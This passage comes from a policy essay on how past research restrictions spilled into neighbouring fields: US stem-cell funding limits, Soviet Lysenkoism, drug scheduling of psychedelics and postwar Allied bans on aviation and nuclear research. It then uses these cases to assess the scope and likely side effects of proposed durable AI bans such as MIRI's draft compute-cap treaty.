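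Other events could also have hurt American companies. Biotechnology shares fell steeply after 2000, and American firms relied heavily on private investors. The first clinical trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells did not begin until 2010, so most of the failures of 2001–2003 were probably in projects that never used these cells. Huang and Jong do not report how American and foreign failure rates compared for treatments made from the patient's own cells alone. If the American disadvantage was as large for those treatments, the policy could have caused it only indirectly, by making investors nervous or reducing shared expertise.

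Their evidence on new projects is also mixed. American companies began 26 cell-therapy projects in 2002 and only 10 in 2005, while foreign companies went from 5 to 24. But the high American figure came a year after the policy, and American companies averaged about 10 new projects a year in 1997–2000, 17 in 2001–2003 and 21 in 2004–2008. Foreign companies grew faster, which may mean that the policy held American companies back or that other countries were catching up.

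Universities' role in the business is also hard to interpret. American universities took part in 15.8 per cent of cell-therapy deals in 1998–2000 and 10.3 per cent in 2001–2003, but their number of deals barely changed, from about 10 before the policy to about 11 after it. Their share fell because the total number of deals rose.

Huang and Jong later published a version of the study in the *Journal of Management Studies*. In a summary for Leiden University, *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, Benda (2019) reports that the number of new American therapies fell sharply under the policy and rose quickly once Obama lifted it. The 2014 figures do not show that rebound. American companies began about 17 projects a year in 2009–2011, fewer than in the previous five years, while the foreign rate rose to 26. The later article covers the mid-1990s to 2012, so it apparently uses different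 data or a different way of counting. Harm beyond hESC research is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that hESC research itself suffered.

### States and foreign laboratories

Federal limits pushed some of the work towards states that would pay for it. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, and several other states set up programmes. Vakili and colleagues cite a figure of $250 million in state money for hESC research in 2007. NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 fiscal year, so the states may have provided nearly three times as much. But Furman and colleagues cite a report that researchers had received only a limited part of the approved state money by 2007.

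State money cannot explain the start of the recovery in 2004, because no state funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Donations and foreign partnerships are more likely reasons for the early improvement, and state grants probably mattered more later. Until about 2007, hESC publications followed similar trends in states that funded the research early, late or never. Afterwards they rose quickly in the early group and fell in the states that provided nothing. California produced 30 per cent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent. Both already had strong biology departments, but because the trends were similar before 2007, the grants probably contributed to the later difference between states.

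The replacement funding also outlasted the policy and spread to other fields. California's stem-cell agency now supports gene therapy too. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, reports that in September the agency's board considered and rejected a $12 million trial of a treatment for unborn children with Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease. Californians might never have created such a large agency if the federal government had funded hESC research freely, so the federal limits may have brought money to neighbouring fields.

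Some scientists moved abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher, left the University of California, San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001, though he announced his move shortly before Bush's decision. Collaborating with scientists abroad was a more common response. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of American human embryonic stem-cell papers had a foreign co-author. Americans in this field worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with strict ones. In other stem-cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

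The policy may also have encouraged other governments to invest. People working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave their countries an opportunity. This shift of research abroad limited the loss to world science. AI Impacts argues that a cluster destroyed by regulation rarely re-forms abroad. That argument fits this case poorly, because the American cluster was never destroyed and laboratories in Israel, Britain, Australia and Singapore already had the skills.

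### Did the limits lead to iPS cells?

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. The next year Yamanaka's group and Thomson's group in Wisconsin each did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) let scientists study many of the same questions without using embryos. Some supporters of Bush's policy saw this as proof that limits on a controversial technology can produce a better one.

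Yamanaka began looking for a way to reprogramme adult cells at the end of 1999, before Bush took office, so the American policy did not start this work. He wanted to avoid the ethical problems of using embryos, but those problems existed regardless of American policy, and Japan had its own rules on embryo research. The idea was also much older than the dispute over human embryonic stem cells. In 1962 the British biologist John Gurdon showed that the nucleus of a mature frog cell could still direct the growth of a tadpole, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 extended the principle to mammals.

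The policy probably favoured iPS cells once they existed. An American laboratory could study them with a federal grant, without separate rooms or donated embryos. In June 2007, after the mouse experiment but before the human ones, Bush ordered NIH to support research on alternatives to embryonic cells, which gave scientists a further reason to adopt iPS cells. They would have had good reasons anyway. For example, a doctor can make iPS cells from a patient with an inherited disease and study how the disease develops in that person's own tissue.

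Research on embryonic stem cells was essential to the invention of induced pluripotent stem cells. Takahashi and Yamanaka began with 24 candidate genes, most of which they chose for their role in embryonic stem cells. Scientists then needed embryonic cells as a standard for judging the new cells. Thomson argued in 2007 that the breakthrough came despite the restrictions, not because of them. A complete worldwide ban on embryonic stem cells, including those of mice, might therefore have delayed induced pluripotent cells. A limit on funding, by contrast, could encourage scientists to look for an alternative without taking away the knowledge they needed to find it.

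Nor can iPS cells explain why American hESC research recovered, since the improvement began two years before the mouse experiment.

### The NIH pause of 2026

On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped approving new human embryonic stem cell (hESC) lines for its research grants while it considers whether the cells are still necessary. NIH said the reason was falling demand (NIH, 2026). It had approved the last new line in December 2023, its spending on hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019, and its spending on induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells was rising. Researchers can still use federal money to study the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease.

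The International Society for Stem Cell Research wants NIH to lift the pause. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the society argues that iPS cells cannot fully replace embryonic ones, which remain the standard for comparison. It also points to late-stage American trials of hESC-based treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Its most practical objection is that the Dickey-Wicker Amendment already bars federal funding for creating new lines, so refusing to fund research on them would not save any embryos. Opponents of embryo research could reply that demand from federally funded researchers gives private laboratories a reason to make new lines. Kheriaty and his co-author, law professor Carter Snead, told NIH to fund research on other stem cells instead.

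The pause will probably do less immediate damage than the 2001 cut-off. Scientists then had about twenty usable lines and no close substitute, while they now have hundreds of lines and a widely used alternative. Existing lines may still be unsuitable for some future treatments, and this will matter more the longer the pause lasts.

Uncertainty could be a greater problem than the shortage of new lines, as it may have been in 2001. The day before the pause, NIH ended funding for research using fetal tissue from elective abortions. The first Trump administration had restricted this research in 2019, and President Biden had removed the restrictions in 2021, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). A scientist planning a ten-year project on embryonic cells might reasonably expect similar reversals.

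Working with foreign partners may also be harder now than it was after 2001. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that NIH awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with a foreign component in 2022–2024, and 38 per cent fewer in the following two years. Foreign laboratories with their own money could still help, as many did under Bush.

NIH stopped accepting comments on 24 April 2026. By early October it had apparently not announced whether it would lift or extend the pause.

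## What happened when research itself was forbidden?

Most of the restrictions described so far left scientists free to do research. The Ming court did not punish people for studying charts, and the American limits on stem-cell work applied only to federal money. Some proposals for an AI ban would outlaw research as well, so this section covers the few cases where governments have done so. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics in 1948, and the Allies forbade aviation research in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Drug laws have never quite outlawed experiments with LSD and similar substances, but for decades they made such work so difficult that few scientists attempted it.

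### The ban on Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics was strong before the ban. Soyfer (2001) stresses that Russian scientists had made many important discoveries, and the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov had gathered a unique seed collection from about 50 countries. His opponent Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with no higher scientific education, denied that genes existed and claimed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He said a breeder could therefore "retrain" a crop in two or three years, while geneticists said they needed four or five to produce a new variety. After the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the government preferred Lysenko's promise of faster results.

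Lysenko won completely at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that opened on 31 July 1948. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that Stalin reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so nobody could safely disagree with it. Three of the eight recanted at once, and all the others did so later except Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

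Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs, their rank or their leadership posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that laboratories had bred for experiments. The Academy of Sciences lost fewer staff than the universities did. Its president, Nikolai's brother Sergei Vavilov, publicly endorsed Lysenko's doctrine, and in return the government let him handle the purge internally. The ban therefore most affected the university teachers who would have trained the next generation.

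Much of the damage to Soviet biology came before the 1948 ban, so comparing the field before and after that year would understate the total harm. Stalin's police shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, and Nikolai Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943.

The ban loosened gradually after Stalin died in 1953. Leningrad State University offered lectures on genetics again in 1955, and a new textbook appeared in 1963. Genetics fully regained its place in teaching only after Nikita Khrushchev, who also supported Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964. Gordin's *Lysenko unemployed* dates the prohibition from 1948 to 1965 but argues against a simple story of Lysenko's rise and fall. One complication is that Lysenko's followers kept many university posts, and the official who had chaired the 1948 meeting ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

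### Medicine, farming and molecular biology

Soviet medicine missed the founding years of modern human genetics. Scientists elsewhere established the correct number of human chromosomes in 1956 and traced Down's syndrome to an extra one in 1959, while Soviet medical schools were still teaching that genes did not exist. The country did not open a new institute of medical genetics until 1969.

Plant breeders coped better, partly by lying about their methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 meeting that his work followed Lysenko's principles. Borinskaya and colleagues take this as a sign that leading breeders went on using Vavilov's ideas in disguise. Luk'ianenko later bred Bezostaya 1, which became one of the most widely grown wheats in the world. Breeders could continue their work by describing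 it differently, whereas scholars in Catholic Italy may have moved to safer subjects under censorship.

Soviet agriculture still suffered. The country was slow to adopt hybrid maize, which American farmers were already growing on most of their maize land by the 1940s. Lysenko also harmed farming directly by making farms adopt methods that did not work. He promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. An estimate of lost harvests would have to separate the harm done by his advice from the harm done by forbidding genetics, and from the great damage done by collective farming.

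The structure of DNA was discovered in 1953, when Soviet biologists could not openly discuss genes. Physicists and chemists did much to revive Soviet genetics. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the physicist Lev Landau and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. The Academy of Sciences began opening genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes in 1956. The geneticist Rapoport found a post at the Institute of Chemical Physics in 1957.

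These institutes could offer shelter because the government needed them for weapons. Borinskaya and colleagues report that ideologists had also planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. This protection had limits. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) recounts that in 1959 Khrushchev publicly rebuked the Academy's Siberian leadership for the appointment of the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin as director of a new institute in Novosibirsk. Radiation biology probably benefited when trained geneticists worked in physics laboratories, but this help came eight years after the dismissals.

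### Did the Soviet ban spread to other sciences?

In 1950 the party extended its campaign to physiology, microbiology and the study of cells. Official meetings celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who said she had watched cells form out of unstructured matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses could turn into bacteria. Cybernetics, sociology and parts of chemistry also came under threat.

Borinskaya and colleagues describe these events as a ripple effect of the 1948 meeting. This is convincing for the study of cells, because a biologist who cannot mention genes will struggle to explain how cells divide. The attacks on sociology and cybernetics are better understood as further results of Stalin's effort to control science, since he could have ordered them even if he had left genetics alone.

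Poverty and isolation did not prevent excellent science in the Soviet Union, where physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958, 1962 and 1964. This suggests that biology declined there for other reasons too. But comparing the two fields exaggerates the effect of the ban, because physics also received far more money.

Comparing Eastern European countries might help estimate how much research the Soviet Union lost under Lysenkoism, which counts of dismissed people do not measure. Soviet allies enforced the doctrine to different degrees. East German biologists mostly ignored it and Hungarians were criticising it by 1953, but it lasted in Romania until the mid-1960s. If the ban itself caused the loss, research on heredity should have fallen furthest behind in Romania, after allowing for how strong each country's biology was beforehand.

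### Drug laws and the laboratory

Drug laws are meant to stop recreational use, but they also cover the small amounts that scientists need. Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, a drug belongs in Schedule I, the strictest category, if people are likely to abuse it, it has no accepted medical use and doctors cannot give it safely. Schedule I included LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, from the start, and MDMA, or ecstasy, was added in 1985. A 1971 United Nations convention requires governments to prohibit such drugs except for scientific and very limited medical purposes.

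Research on psilocybin remained legal for anyone with a licence. In Britain in 2013, a licence took about a year to obtain and cost thousands of pounds, and only three hospitals had one. Every hospital could keep heroin, which is more dangerous than psilocybin but has a recognised medical use there. A laboratory that wanted less than a milligram of psilocybin faced the same rules as one that wanted enough for a clinical trial.

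Even licensed scientists struggled to buy banned drugs, because few manufacturers would make them to medical standards. David Nutt, a pharmacologist at Imperial College London, received a quote of at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin. A Canadian team waited more than four years for permission to import MDMA for a trial that the health ministry had already approved. Ethics committees hesitated, and because most public funders gave no money, small charities paid for much of the work.

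In *Illegal drugs laws*, Nutt calls the result of drug prohibition "perhaps the greatest restrictions of medical and life sciences research". That is hard to accept given the Soviet suppression of genetics, in which scientists lost their careers and sometimes their lives. But the international drug conventions apply in most of the world and have lasted much longer.

Between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, psychiatrists published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD, covering about 40,000 patients. Research on people then almost stopped for decades.

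Neuroscience mainly lost a way to study perception and consciousness. Psychedelics act on the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein common in the brain's outer layer, and scientists had few other ways to activate it in human volunteers. In 2012 a brain-scanning study found that psilocybin reduced activity in a network linked to self-reflection, although many people had expected a drug with such vivid effects to increase it. Suitable scanners had existed since the early 1990s, so scientists could have discovered this up to twenty years sooner.

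Some laws also restricted chemicals that nobody was using for pleasure. In 2013 Britain banned methoxetamine, a recreational substitute for the anaesthetic ketamine. To stop dealers from switching to something similar, the government put a family of related compounds in its strictest category. Scientists had not tested most of them, even in rodents. Some might be safer than ketamine, which can damage the bladder, but the ban made it harder to find out.

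Neuroscience as a whole kept growing. Researchers developed new antidepressants and learned a great deal about addiction, using drugs that were easier to obtain. The bans harmed only research on questions for which psychedelics or cannabis were the best tools.

### Drug laws or stricter trials?

Stricter standards for medical research may also explain the decline. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required manufacturers to prove in controlled trials that their products worked. Many early LSD studies had no control group. Psychedelics are also hard to test against a placebo, since patients can usually tell which they have taken. The historian Matthew Oram argues that the new standard of proof did more than prohibition to end research on LSD as a treatment.

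The timing partly supports him. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s, several years before the Controlled Substances Act. A team in Maryland went on giving psychedelics to patients until the mid-1970s, so the act did not end research immediately. But Congress had first restricted the sale of LSD in 1965, and official hostility was growing. At a Senate hearing in 1966, Robert Kennedy asked why LSD projects that had been worthwhile six months earlier no longer were.

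MDMA is a better test because the government restricted it long after the trial rules had changed. Some American therapists were using it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers published the first controlled trial of MDMA as a treatment 25 years after it entered Schedule I. In that trial, about 80 per cent of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder improved on MDMA, compared with about 20 per cent on placebo. The delay suggests that scheduling slowed research, although MDMA was also out of patent, which gave companies little reason to pay for trials.

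Ketamine's history also suggests that drug laws discouraged research. It was never in Schedule I, and in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a form of it for depression. But ketamine also had the advantage of being an established anaesthetic with reliable manufacturers. Most likely, stricter trials would have ended much of the early LSD research anyway, and drug laws then discouraged scientists from replacing it with better studies.

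Research has since recovered, although the drugs' legal category has not changed. Donors paid for new university centres, as they had for stem-cell laboratories under Bush. The first British trial of psilocybin for depression, published in 2016, had 12 patients, and a trial published in 2022 had 233. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health gave its first grant in about fifty years to test a classic psychedelic as a treatment. A company reported in June 2025 that psilocybin had outperformed a placebo in a late-stage trial, though modestly.

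Scientific standards are still an obstacle. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial, in part because most patients had guessed correctly whether they had taken the drug.

### What the Allies banned in Germany and Japan

The occupying powers restricted research after 1945 to prevent Germany and Japan from rearming. In Germany, the Control Council's *Law No. 25* (1946) prohibited applied research on subjects including nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines and shipbuilding. Serious offenders could face the death penalty. Fundamental research on the same subjects was legal if the institute gave written notice and did not need equipment that would be valuable for military work. Stamm-Kuhlmann, in *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration*, explains that the law largely followed the British policy of tolerating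 research in general and controlling only specific fields.

When West Germany gained its own government in 1949, the Western Allies kept their powers over civil aviation and research related to disarmament, according to the terms printed in the Federal Register. West Germany regained control of its aviation in May 1955. By then many of its best aircraft and rocket engineers had gone to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France, and some had been forced to go.

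General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, banned the separation of uranium-235 in Japan in *SCAPIN-47* (1945). Two months later, in *SCAPIN-301* (1945), he ordered the Japanese government to dissolve every aviation company by the end of the year. The order also prohibited all teaching, research and experiments in aeronautics and aerodynamics, as well as the ownership of working models. Japanese aviation stayed under Allied control until the occupation ended in 1952, according to The Japan Times' *Up up and away* (2007).

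MacArthur's staff soon relaxed the rules on research. In a note attached to *SCAPIN-984* (1946), an official admitted that there had been no clear policy and wrote that "innocent research should be encouraged". Laboratories could then do any work without a warlike purpose if they reported on it twice a year. The following month, *SCAPIN-1017* (1946) replaced the blanket ban on aerodynamics with a ban on research and organised teaching aimed at making or flying aircraft. Engineers could now, at least on paper, study how air flows around a train.

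The rules for nuclear research became stricter in January 1947, when the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy, banned all Japanese research on atomic energy, whether fundamental or applied. The policy allowed the processing of radioactive material for purposes such as medicine, but only with MacArthur's approval in each case. Its text survives in an Australian diplomatic cable, *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1947).

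American soldiers had already destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for experiments, in November 1945. The machines were of little use for making a bomb, and the physicist Yoshio Nishina had hoped to use his for biology and medicine, so their loss was a clear spillover into neighbouring fields. The US War Department later admitted that destroying them had been a mistake. Theoretical physics needed no such equipment and continued to do well. Several leading physicists moved to the United States, including the future Nobel laureates Yoichiro Nambu and Masatoshi Koshiba.

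### From fighter planes to bullet trains

Japan's aircraft engineers mostly stayed in Japan, and the railways hired many of them. Koyama (2002), in *From the old military technology in Japan to the railway technology*, reports that the staff of the national railways' research institute grew from 385 to 1,162 in 1945. That year the railways as a whole recruited 124 experienced graduates, 82 of whom had worked for the army, the navy or the Central Aviation Research Institute.

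Several of the newcomers later led laboratories that developed the Shinkansen, the high-speed "bullet train" that opened in 1964:

| Engineer | Wartime work | Contribution to the railways |
|---|---|---|
| Tadashi Matsudaira | Vibration in the navy's Zero fighter | Suspension that kept fast trains stable |
| Tadanao Miki | Design of a fast bomber and a suicide glider | Light, streamlined train bodies |
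| Tatsuo Yamamura | Electric motors for wind tunnels | Small, powerful train motors |
| Hajime Kawanabe | Army engineering | Automatic train control |

Matsudaira applied what he had learned about vibration in aircraft to trains. An aircraft wing can flutter at high speed because the vibration draws energy from the passing air. Similarly, a railway carriage's wheels can sway from side to side, drawing energy from the train's own motion. If the train goes fast enough, it may leave the rails. Matsudaira recognised the swaying as the same kind of self-sustaining vibration, and his laboratory designed a suspension for trains travelling at 250 kilometres an hour.

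The historian Takashi Nishiyama has written the fullest account of this movement. In *From Kamikaze Aircraft to the Bullet Train* (2003), he describes the Shinkansen's body as essentially a wingless aeroplane. In *Cross-Disciplinary Technology Transfer in Trans-World War II Japan*, he argues that the engineers' own migration was the most important part of the transfer.

What the aircraft engineers contributed is less clear. Koyama follows the usual account, in which they introduced theory to railwaymen who had relied on experiment. But *The Engineering Culture of the Japanese National Railways around World War II* (2007) argues that railway engineers already had academic research on vibration but were too conservative to apply it to their designs. On this view, the navy men mainly contributed a willingness to build new things.

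Other engineers went into the car industry, according to Physics Today's *From planes to trains* (2015), a review of Nishiyama's book. Tatsuo Hasegawa, for example, had designed aircraft during the war and later led the development of the first Toyota Corolla. Hideo Itokawa, who had designed an army fighter, founded Japan's space-science programme. Some researchers did not have to change fields at first. Wijeyeratne found in *Take the Engines, Leave the Engineers* (2025) that Japanese scientists advised the American teams investigating their wartime work, and in some cases received money to resume projects that had stopped at the surrender.

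The research ban only partly explains the bullet train. By the time MacArthur prohibited aviation research in November 1945, the military had collapsed and its engineers were already looking for work. The ban mattered more afterwards, because it kept them from returning to aircraft for seven years. Japan had been planning a high-speed line since 1938, and career railwaymen supplied essential parts of the design. Hideo Shima chose to put motors along the whole train instead of using a locomotive, and Yoichi Hoshino worked out how to lay rails welded into lengths of 1,500 metres. France later built fast trains without a ban on aircraft. The former military engineers probably improved the Shinkansen and helped Japan build it sooner, but Japan might well have built one without them.

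The ban helped Japan's railways but hurt its aircraft industry. It shut Japanese companies out of aviation while the rest of the world moved from propellers to jets, and they never became major builders of airliners.

### Why the effects differed

| Research restricted | What scientists could still do | What happened to neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics in the Soviet Union, 1948 to mid-1960s | Physics, chemistry and disguised plant breeding | Medicine and cell biology suffered; radiation biology later gained some geneticists |
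| Psychedelics, mainly from 1970 | Licensed experiments and work on other drugs | Parts of neuroscience and psychiatry stalled, then recovered |
| Aviation in Japan, 1945–1952 | Almost any engineering unrelated to aircraft | Railways and car-making gained engineers |
| Atomic energy in Japan, 1945–1952 | Theoretical physics | Biology and medicine lost the use of cyclotrons |

Harm spread most easily when the authorities banned something that neighbouring fields needed for their own work. Doctors need to understand heredity, and some brain researchers need drugs that alter consciousness. Railway engineers did not need aeroplanes, but they did need people who understood vibration and air flow. After June 1946 those people could use nearly everything they knew as long as they did not apply it to aircraft. By contrast, a Soviet geneticist who moved to a medical school in 1949 could not use his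 main expertise there.

Displaced people also need an employer. Japan's railways were hiring in 1945, and the occupiers did not object to improving trains. Soviet universities had orders to dismiss geneticists, so other biology departments took a risk by employing them. In Germany, foreign governments competed for the displaced engineers and gained much of the benefit of their work. Japanese engineers might also have left to work on American aircraft. *Engineering War and Peace in Modern Japan by Takashi Nishiyama*, a scholarly review, notes that Nishiyama attributes their decision to stay partly to family duties and to hostility towards Japanese people in the United States.

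The length of the ban mattered too, because it determined how much training was lost. Matsudaira and his colleagues were still mid-career when the ban on aviation ended, and Japanese universities could teach aeronautics again after a gap of about seven years. Soviet universities taught Lysenko's biology for about sixteen years, and some of the people they trained later taught it to others.

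## What would a durable AI ban forbid, and which fields share its tools?

A durable AI ban prohibits developing AI beyond some level and is meant to last for decades or indefinitely. How much it would affect other fields depends on its scope. The narrowest version would cap the computing power used to train any single system. A wider one would also restrict research into better training methods. Governments could go further and limit who may make or own advanced chips, or they could outlaw machine learning altogether. Machine learning means building a program by adjusting it to fit data instead of writing its rules by hand, and nearly all modern AI depends on it.

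The best-known call for an AI ban leaves most of its scope undefined. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement is not a request for a temporary pause. The accompanying text distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, but it gives no technical limit for telling them apart.

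The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which they think might last decades. Their draft would cap training and limit research and chips.

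National lawmakers have also proposed bans, with bills in the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026.

The table shows what each kind of ban would leave to researchers in other fields.

| Scope of the ban | Chips and data centres | Software | Trained people | Published methods | Models already in use |
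|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Available | Available | Free to work elsewhere | Continue to appear | Stay, without larger successors |
| Cap plus limits on research | Available | Available, but some upgrades unlawful | Free to change fields, perhaps under monitoring | No new work on better general-purpose training | Stay, with little improvement |
| Limits on chips | Registered, inspected and scarcer | Available, with fewer machines to run it | Fewer jobs in chip design | New chip designs restricted | Stay while the chips last |
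| Ban on machine learning | Available for other work | Largely unlawful | Unable to use their main skill | Unlawful to apply | Withdrawn unless exempt |

### How widely scientists use AI

Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across much of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity is a standard example, and AI increasingly fits the description. A restriction on such a technology can therefore affect fields the people who drafted the restriction never had in mind.

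The broadest measure of AI's spread through science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers reported research that used AI, and compared its judgements with those of experts.

The model achieved an F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. If the two shares were equal, about one in eight flagged papers would be a mistake, and the model would miss about one in eight AI papers. False alarms could make up a larger share of flagged papers in fields where AI is rare. If 2 papers in 100 used AI and the model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about one false alarm for every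 two papers it flagged correctly.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists were adopting AI at an accelerating rate. Scientists who used it published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

These ratios do not show what scientists would lose under a ban, because ambitious or well-funded researchers may adopt AI sooner and would probably have published more than their colleagues anyway. Hao and colleagues also found that research using AI concentrates on topics with plentiful data, which narrows the range of science as a whole. Without AI, some researchers might return to neglected questions, which would offset part of the loss.

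The study's biggest limitation for judging a ban is that it covers several eras of AI. A biologist who sorted cell images with a simple program in 2005 counts as an AI user, just like one who uses the latest language model. Only a ban on machine learning in general would affect the older methods, many of which run on an ordinary computer. Counting papers also doesn't show which scientists find AI convenient and which could not do their work without it.

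### A cap on the largest training runs

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and developers measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues set their limits on that total because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
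| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless exempt |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an older model | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The owners of these models could keep running them. Many of the models are free to download, so Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from using them anyway.

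Such a cap could affect other sciences, such as protein research. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, so a laboratory could build something similar without asking permission. ESM3, a 2024 model that can design new proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, so a successor would need an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto them.

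Under a cap, other fields could still use most of the tools they share with AI. Scientists could keep using the same chips and the same software, such as PyTorch, a free model-building library that began at Facebook. Computing might become cheaper for them at first, if AI companies had chips to spare. Later it could become more expensive, because those companies also pay for much of the development of new chips and software.

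A cap would not stop models from improving, either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as researchers find better methods. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 27 times as many. Progress might slow without large experiments to learn from, but other fields would probably still get better tools.

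*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft treaty for a cap. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a temporary cap and a separate, permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the cap would pause development of systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit, until a federal review process is in place.

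The pauses that AI companies announced in the summer of 2026 were too short for suppliers to close or students to choose other subjects, so they are not evidence of what a durable ban would do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some training for several weeks.

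### Limits on research into better methods

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because AI methods improve every year, and those same improvements would keep giving other fields better tools. If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

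The draft treaty restricts research on training general-purpose AI more effectively or with much less computing. It also covers ways of spreading training across many small sites, which would help people avoid inspection. The treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

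Under the draft, research on specific applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling would stay legal. Scher and colleagues hope the harm outside AI would be negligible, though they accept that restrictions within AI might have to be broad.

That hope depends on separating general methods from specialised ones, which is often difficult. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages, and biologists now use it to model proteins. Discoveries in biology could also improve language models. A biologist who found a way to train protein models with a tenth of the computing might have found a way to train language models with less computing too. She could ask the technical body whether she may publish, but its answer might change, because in an emergency its director could change which research is restricted for up to thirty days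 without waiting for the member governments to agree.

The list of approved techniques creates a similar problem. It applies to every training run above 10²² operations, including those for weather forecasting or medicine, unless the technical body grants an exemption. A climate scientist with a better technique would have to test it on a small model or wait for approval.

Restricting research would also affect people more directly than a cap. Scher and colleagues estimate the number who would be involved:

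| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People considered critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Many of the 5,000 have skills that laboratories and industries outside AI want, so those employers could gain recruits. But they might have to accept some surveillance, because the draft allows officials to interview researchers in areas close to the restricted ones, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues point to a friendlier precedent, an international centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

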